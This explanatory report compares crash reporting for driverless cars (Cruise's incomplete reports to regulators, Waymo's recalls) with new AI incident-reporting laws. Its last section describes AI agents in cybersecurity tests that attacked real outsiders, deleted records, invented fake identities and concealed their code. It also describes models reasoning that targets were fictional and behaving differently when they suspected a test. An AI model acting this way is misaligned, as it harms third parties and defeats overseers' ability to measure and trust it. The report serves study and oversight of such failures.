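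NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists other weaknesses. Some manufacturers learn of a crash almost immediately from the car's data link, while others hear of it only if the owner complains, so a company with better equipment can look worse. First reports may be incomplete, and companies must pass on new information they receive but don't have to look for it. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold three of the fields most useful to an engineer at another company: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating within its design conditions.

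The order also defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death, so it doesn't require a report when a car does something dangerous but no crash results. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, but it has to learn of them some other way.

### What Cruise told its regulators

A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 tested the reporting duty of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. At about 9:30 p.m. a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

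By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published in January 2024. Cruise staff met with NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials that day. They planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself", and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly.

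The California DMV's account is harsher. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage shown to DMV staff ended when the car first stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone in the meetings, but Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report had almost nothing on dealings between the two companies.

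Cruise filed its one-day report with NHTSA on October 3 and its ten-day report on October 11. The form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but both reports left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. NHTSA got the one-day report on time, but the report was false.

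Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on October 3. The DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA, a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023), then asked Cruise for the longer footage and received it on October 13. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, learned on October 11 that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. It received its own copy on October 19, according to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). So the state regulators got the facts through other agencies before Cruise provided them.

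After the Blue Cut fire, investigators could check the solar plants' accounts against the grid owners' recordings, but the best evidence of the Cruise crash came from the car's own cameras, and Cruise controlled that evidence.

### The recall and the penalties

The car dragged the pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision. After an impact, the collision detection subsystem determined whether the car stayed put or pulled out of traffic. It classified this collision as a hit from the side, so the car pulled over. The engineering firm Exponent also found a lesser error in the car's map, which did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane.

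Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 systems running the driverless software. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to estimate how often the error could recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, which would be rare for a small fleet. All the companies carrying passengers in California drove just over 2 million driverless miles in the three months to May 2024, and at that pace the error would cause one such collision every 1 to 12 years. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven more than 270 million miles, and the same error would cause between 3 and 27 such collisions over that distance.

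The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later and submitted the recall on November 2.

The later fines were small, about $2.1 million in total. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld the full story, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise settled with NHTSA for $1.5 million in September 2024. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

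NHTSA's settlement also imposed duties that no other company had. For at least two years, Cruise was to report its mileage by zip code, its software updates, its known traffic violations and its own safety benchmarks, normally every 90 days. This covers much of the information that the general order does not collect. But Cruise stopped operating, and in January 2025 NHTSA closed its investigation, citing the recall and the fact that none of the company's software was still on public roads. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) shows how much the agency can learn when it requests information. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which were collisions.

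### Waymo's failures without crashes

Waymo's best-known failures mostly involved no collision, so the general order did not reveal them. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, counted at least 19 similar violations that school year. Waymo issued a software recall in December, but the district reported more violations afterward. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, opened its own investigation.

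Regulators acted faster after the freeway failures. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video showed another Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits and stays in place until the company corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

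Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It was the company's second freeway halt of the year. By November 30, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

The DMV acted within six days and did not have to wait for a finished investigation or an injury. The company loses business until it fixes the problem, as wind farms did under Australia's restriction, so the regulator does not have to work out the repair itself.

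### How safe are the cars on average?

Waymo's main defense is its overall record. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo also says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents.

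The difference is large, as is the distance it covers, and small errors in the comparison probably can't explain it. But Waymo did the analysis, and the result depends on what counts as a comparable human driver. The comparison has to match the cities, kinds of road and conditions, and allow for unreported human crashes. Outsiders can count Waymo's crashes in NHTSA's data, but they depend on the company for the mileage, or in California on its filings with the CPUC.

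Even a correct average injury rate cannot show whether the cars handle a particular situation properly. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the injury count does not reflect the danger to a child who might step out. An average over all roads also cannot show whether freeway driving is safe, which was the DMV's question.

### Which rules have changed for everyone?

The responses to these incidents differ in whom they bind and how long they take:

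| Response | Whom it binds | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | One company's fleet | Cruise's software recall | 31 days after the crash |
| Permit condition | One company in one state | Cruise's suspension | 22 days after the crash |
| Permit condition | One company in one state | Waymo's freeway ban | 6 days after the Route 101 closure |
| General requirement | Every driverless passenger service in the state | California's 2024 reporting rule | 17 months after the proposal |

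Few general requirements have changed because of an incident. The clearest example of one that did is a reporting rule. In November 2024 the CPUC ordered companies to report "stoppage events", in which a car does not move when it should. Companies must also give the time, place and details of each collision, citation and complaint, instead of only quarterly totals. The commission argued that incidents without a collision could give early warning of a more serious one. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the rule to cars that had blocked traffic, light rail and emergency crews. The CPUC proposed the rule in May 2023, more than four months before the Cruise crash, so that crash cannot have prompted it.

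The Cruise case may have influenced one part of the CPUC's final rule. In its settlement, Cruise agreed to send collision reports to the CPUC as well as NHTSA. The final rule put a similar duty on every operator, with a one-day deadline (CPUC, 2024). But the 2023 proposal had already included detailed collision reports, so the connection is uncertain.

A 2024 California law, effective July 2026, lets police send the maker a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. This helps with enforcement but leaves the traffic law itself unchanged.

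At the federal level, by contrast, the main change after the Cruise crash was to loosen reporting requirements, with NHTSA lengthening the deadline and cutting the number of reports. Its reasons are sensible up to a point, and the Cruise case partly supports them, because a fast report was no use when it left out the main fact. But one reason was that companies contact the agency directly after notable crashes, and when Cruise did so, its staff did not mention the dragging.

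None of these changes requires a car to stay still when someone may be underneath it, or sets a test for recognizing a closed lane. The Cruise recall applied only to Cruise, and the DMV's restriction applies only to Waymo, so neither requires competitors to check their software for the same weakness. NERC's early reports on solar plants were not binding, but they described each cause in enough detail for other owners to check their own equipment. The public version of Exponent's report on the Cruise crash omits confidential business information.

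### What a software update makes easier

Repairing driverless cars is much simpler than repairing inverters plant by plant. Cruise and General Motors owned every recalled car, so they had no outside owners to notify or persuade. Cruise wrote the new software and sent it over the air to its supervised test cars, according to NHTSA (2023), and had to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service. Company fleet cars are also fairly new and similar, so old hardware is less of an obstacle than it was for the inverters that needed exemptions.

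When cars share the same software, a flaw can affect all of them. Cruise estimated that 100 percent of the recalled systems had the defect because they all ran the same subsystem. A faulty update would reach a whole fleet as quickly as a good one, and the general order does not require companies to tell NHTSA what each update changes. Quick delivery also does not prove that a repair works, as Austin found when Waymo's cars kept passing its school buses after a repair.

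An easy repair can also remove the pressure for a general rule. After Cruise recalled its software and left the business, NHTSA had no defect to pursue at that company, and the recall gave it no occasion to ask whether other makers' cars would have failed the same way.

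## What must AI developers report when something goes wrong?

The federal crash-reporting order covers driverless cars and driver assistance. Reporting duties for general AI models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, are newer and come from a few states and the European Union. California has required reports of certain failures since January 2026. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable models.

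### Who has to report, and how soon

The state laws share most of their wording. They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the final text of the state's RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Each applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to do so. These larger developers also have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

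All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

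A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. It sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage.

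| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the law makes public | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | Nothing | Set by each member state |
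| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Nothing | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly anonymized summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
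| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Yearly anonymized summary, the first by January 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |

California, New York and Illinois all give a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, after it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, the ordinary deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after "discovering" it. In New York and Illinois, it is 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

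Article 55 of the AI Act covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and 15 days for most other serious harm. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

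#### What the EU's 2026 amendments changed

The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. They kept Article 73's start date of August 2, 2026 but postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. For uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running the electricity supply, those rules now begin 16 months later than planned, on December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they begin a year late, on August 2, 2028.

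Article 73 is in force, but no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so its reporting duty appears to apply to no one yet. Article 55 is unaffected and has applied since August 2025. So in December 2026, the duties that apply to developers are those in Article 55 and California's law.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The state laws have no such exclusion. They require a developer to state in its report whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and they can cover a model still in training.

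### Would a near miss count?

Mostly not. Four invented events show where the definitions stop:

| Event | State laws | EU law for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a company's records, and the company loses $20 million | No report | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days under the code |
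| A model lies to its developer in everyday use to avoid monitoring | Report only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report unless harm or a security breach follows |
| An AI agent tries to shut down a water plant, and a worker stops it | No report | No report |

The third event is the only kind of near miss that the state laws cover, and its conditions are narrow. The model must deceive the *developer*, so deceiving a customer does not count, and the developer has to judge whether the risk has materially increased. The definition gives no measure for that judgment.

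The solar loss during the Blue Cut fire, which left no customer without power, would not have met any of these tests. If an AI agent managing solar plants had caused it, no state law would have required a report. European law would not have required one either, because the disruption was reversible. Yet the Blue Cut investigation and the ones that followed were valuable because they exposed weaknesses before a blackout did.

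Grid engineers could measure a near miss in megawatts, so NERC could set a threshold for analyzing events, debate whether 500 megawatts was too high, and lower it. A threshold for AI would need a similar measure of near misses. Without one, a duty to report every near miss might produce thousands of reports about trivial errors, or leave each company to decide what counts as a near miss.

Even the thresholds for actual harm are uncertain. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified a key problem: the "serious incident" threshold is difficult to apply uniformly. For example, a blackout that engineers repair within a day is plainly serious, but a company could argue that it is not irreversible. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, after the Act's August deadline, and the draft does not cover general-purpose models.

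### What happens after a report

After an incident on the grid was reported, investigators still needed recordings, information from other owners of the same equipment, an explanation of the cause, and somebody with the power to change the requirements. The AI laws provide some of this in Europe but little of it in the United States.

#### Records

To replay an AI failure, as manufacturers replayed the Blue Cut fault into their inverters, investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the inputs it received and a log of each action it took. Even then, the model might respond differently, because the output of many models is partly random.

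None of the state laws requires developers to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct an incident. They require developers to keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, and Illinois also requires them to keep the auditor's report. A company could comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct an incident, as happened at solar plants that stored only one reading every five minutes.

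The EU's rules are stronger. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the 2026 amendments postponed these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for software that a company can update overnight, and it still allows urgent repairs once the provider has given notice.

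#### Information from others

One flaw in a widely used model may affect every business that runs it. NERC dealt with the equivalent problem by sending questions to all registered owners, although many did not know the answers. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois give the offices that receive AI reports no comparable power. Only the developer has to report, though a hospital or bank that uses the model may submit a report, as a member of the public can.

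European law also regulates deployers, the organizations that use AI systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office new investigatory powers, except in areas such as law enforcement and finance, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

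An authority also needs a way to learn of incidents that a company does not report. After the Cruise crash, one regulator heard the missing facts from another. For AI models, the most likely source is an employee. California and Illinois protect workers responsible for handling these risks who disclose a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. New York's final act omits such protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

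#### Finding the cause

Article 73 requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. PRC-030-1 puts a similar duty on the owners of solar and wind plants. In both cases the company investigates itself, although EU providers must also cooperate with the authorities.

The state laws do not require anyone to find the cause of an incident. A report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, whereas NHTSA requires car companies to pass on new information they receive.

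New York can go further without a new law, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. The office could use this power to require a statement of the cause, and perhaps the supporting logs.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first such state mandate. The audit covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, but incident reporting is in a separate section. An auditor would therefore check the developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but not necessarily whether it had reported each one.

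#### Changing the requirements

FERC can order a new technical standard, but the state offices that receive AI incident reports cannot. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures and only requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions concerning which models and companies the law covers. These do not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

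New York and Illinois are a little more flexible because their yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law, though their legislatures would still have to pass those changes.

The technical requirements on a frontier model come mostly from the developer's own safety framework. A large developer can be fined for not following its framework. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. After an incident, a company could therefore quickly bind itself to a new safeguard. But it could also remove a safeguard through the same procedure, and its changes don't bind competitors that have the same weakness.

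In Europe, a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, which can include taking a dangerous system off the market. Similar restrictions took effect quickly on South Australian wind farms and Waymo's freeway service. Such a measure applies to one provider's system, so a change for every provider would have to come through technical standards, further Commission rules or an amendment to the Act. But national authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, so one body receives reports from across the EU.

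### What the public can learn

As of early December 2026, no official total of incidents was due yet under the state laws. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first summary. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Article 73 does not require the EU to publish a summary.

The underlying reports will stay confidential and are exempt from public records requests in all three states. California officials may share them with lawmakers and the governor, but CalMatters notes that those copies may omit material that companies call trade secrets. The public summaries will contain only anonymized, combined information. A rival developer might learn from them how many incidents occurred without learning which safeguard to check. NERC's public reports gave solar plant owners that kind of detail.

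Until the summaries appear, the main public records are voluntary collections that rely heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project online since 2020, takes submissions from the public, most of them news stories. Its editors group stories about the same event into one incident, and they have catalogued more than a thousand incidents, including wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and deepfake fraud. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find and classify news reports from around the world.

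The OECD has also tried to standardize incident reports. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event that leads to harm and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly do so, which gives near misses their own category. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Governments do not have to use it. The EU wants its own reporting to align with international efforts such as the OECD monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

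These collections are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but they cannot show how often AI fails. Suppose that an AI agent carries out 10 million tasks in its first year and causes harm in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 cases. Journalists report 1 percent of them, so a database lists ten. The next year the agent carries out 100 million tasks and causes harm in one of every 20,000, or 5,000 cases. Journalists have become more interested in AI and report 2 percent, so the database lists 100. The number of listed cases has risen tenfold even though the failure rate has halved.

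The state summaries will have part of the same problem. Developers do not have to report how many people use a model or how many tasks it performs, much as NHTSA's order does not collect mileage. The definitions are also so narrow that a total of zero could leave out thousands of smaller failures.

### What developers object to

OpenAI and Meta lobbied against California's bill, McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. In New York, the 72-hour deadline was among the most contentious points, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The legislature kept the deadline but made concessions on other parts of the bill. It dropped mandatory outside audits and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI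 safety and transparency bill*.

Overlapping laws make reporting more burdensome. One incident could require reports to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and the EU, on different schedules. A developer's engineers would have to establish whether the event met each definition while they were still trying to contain it. NHTSA relaxed its one-day deadline for reporting car crashes partly because of the burden on companies' staff.

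There is a strong case that the state deadlines are manageable. The reports are a few sentences long, and the 72 hours start only when the developer has grounds to believe that an incident occurred. The definitions cover only extreme events, so most developers should rarely have to file. All three states also provide for companies to comply through an equivalent federal rule, if there is one. The case is weaker for Europe's Article 73, where the provider also has to investigate. However, a company can send an incomplete first report, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes a plan to limit Article 73 reports to fundamental rights violations in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules.

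A detailed account of how a model got around its monitoring could help someone else do the same, and the California Legislature gave public safety as a reason for keeping reports out of public records. That justifies withholding some details from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping other developers entirely uninformed when their models may have the same weakness. None of the three state laws requires the authorities to send other developers warnings like NERC's alerts.

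The last objection is that reporting an incident may expose a developer to liability. A developer may fear that a report amounts to admitting fault, particularly if a customer had modified the model. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original bill, she promised in a memo that a developer could describe the limits of what it knew about a model modified by an unaffiliated company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as an attempt to reduce the liability that comes with reporting. The final text replaced that wording with a broader clause that preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

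New York and Illinois also state that their laws create no new right for private parties to sue. But none of the three laws bars incident reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits brought on other grounds, and all three preserve existing legal remedies. A company's lawyers therefore still have a reason to keep the "short and plain statement" very short, which would make it less useful to engineers.

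## What have investigations of AI agent incidents changed?

Investigations of AI agent incidents have mostly changed how organizations test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using websites. In the summer of 2026, several developers and a British government laboratory disclosed that agents under test had attacked real systems outside the test. California's reporting law would probably not have covered the British laboratory's case, because the agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

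### What the agents did

On July 21, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its internal models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said it noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, stopped its cybersecurity tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists two later OpenAI notices about other incidents, nine OpenAI reports of misaligned behavior (conduct its developers did not intend), and similar cases at Meta and Google.

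Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes what happened:

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
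|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | Simulated, until it concluded otherwise |
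| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

The fullest investigation examined a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organizations.

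In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

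AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The conditions explain why an attack was possible, but not why Mythos 5 acted against outsiders more often (nine of 43 runs) than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35).

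Faulty instructions explain a little more of the misconduct. In some runs, the instructions prohibited the only intended route, and Mythos 5 tried it anyway in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI also saw the misconduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

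### Who investigated, and with what records

AISI had run the failed test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was a neutral investigator. They shared findings, and on October 23 each published its own analysis. AISI also arranged to give the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. For its own four incidents, Anthropic signed an extendable eight-week agreement that lets METR question employees and read transcripts from outside the incident period.

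OpenAI published a technical report on its Hugging Face incident in August, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, published their own short investigation. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, contained almost none of the model's reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders have to trust the company's interpretation.

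The investigators had far better records than the engineers who studied solar plants. A transcript contains each command an agent ran, the response it received, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote as it worked).

Finding the right transcripts was harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 of them and missed a group in which the models also had internet access. It found that group, and the fourth incident, while assembling files for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for review by a Claude model. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

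Published accounts of other incidents often lack basic facts. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 22 incidents, and in nine of them it is unknown whether the agent could have finished its task without breaking the rules. An open internet connection contributed to 19 of the 22.

Even deciding whether an agent caused the harm can be difficult. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a project in which two AI models labeled each incident separately. The models agreed least on whether an agent's decision was responsible. In one case, a headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

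### What the replays showed

Engineers had replayed the Blue Cut fault into inverters, and AISI did something similar with Mythos 5. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, changed parts of it, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's commands.

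The agent's original summary had described real people as "personas", so the agent had passed its own error on to itself. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral descriptions. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Most runs stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and three of the 25 still continued the attack.

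An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than the facts that should have made it unnecessary. AISI's original instructions did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because testers assumed the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary.

Other models behaved inconsistently too. Six of the seven that AISI compared often continued the attack in situations where they had said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what researchers asked. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

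The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument for treating the maintainer as fictional. The most common, in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. All of the bad arguments favored continuing the attack, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning". A similar pattern appeared at OpenAI. Before the Hugging Face attack, according to *AI Safety* (2026), an agent noted that an exploit was outside the intended scope but justified it by pointing to what another agent had done.

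Anthropic replayed its Mythos 5 incident involving the malicious package and got a similar but less extreme result. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behavior changed little. It did stop when the evidence was unambiguous.

### Do newer models behave better?

AISI also wrote 100 new simulated cybersecurity exercises in which an agent could attack an uninvolved party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it held back.

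| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
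| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did much better than Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring, since a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8 percent figure may be too low.

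Anthropic's replays were less favorable to the same models. In an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. AISI had measured 1 percent or less for the latter two. The figures don't contradict each other, because the exercises differed, but a low rate in one set of scenarios is evidently weak evidence of a low rate in another.

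#### Why a model that suspects a test complicates replay

An inverter responds to the voltage wave the same way on a laboratory bench as in the desert, but a language model may detect signs that its surroundings are artificial and behave differently. It may attack more freely if it infers that its targets are fictional, or behave better if it infers that researchers are checking its conduct.

Suppose a model attacks in half of all runs when it doesn't suspect that its conduct is being checked, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a check in 2 percent of runs, researchers will measure an attack rate of 49 percent. If a later version has the same tendencies but suspects a check in 90 percent of runs, the measured rate will fall to 5 percent, although the model is no safer in real work.

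Something like this may have happened with Claude. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. AISI therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training. Anthropic thinks its training changes probably helped.

The difficulty is growing. In a separate Anthropic audit, researchers looked inside the models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. They found such signs in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

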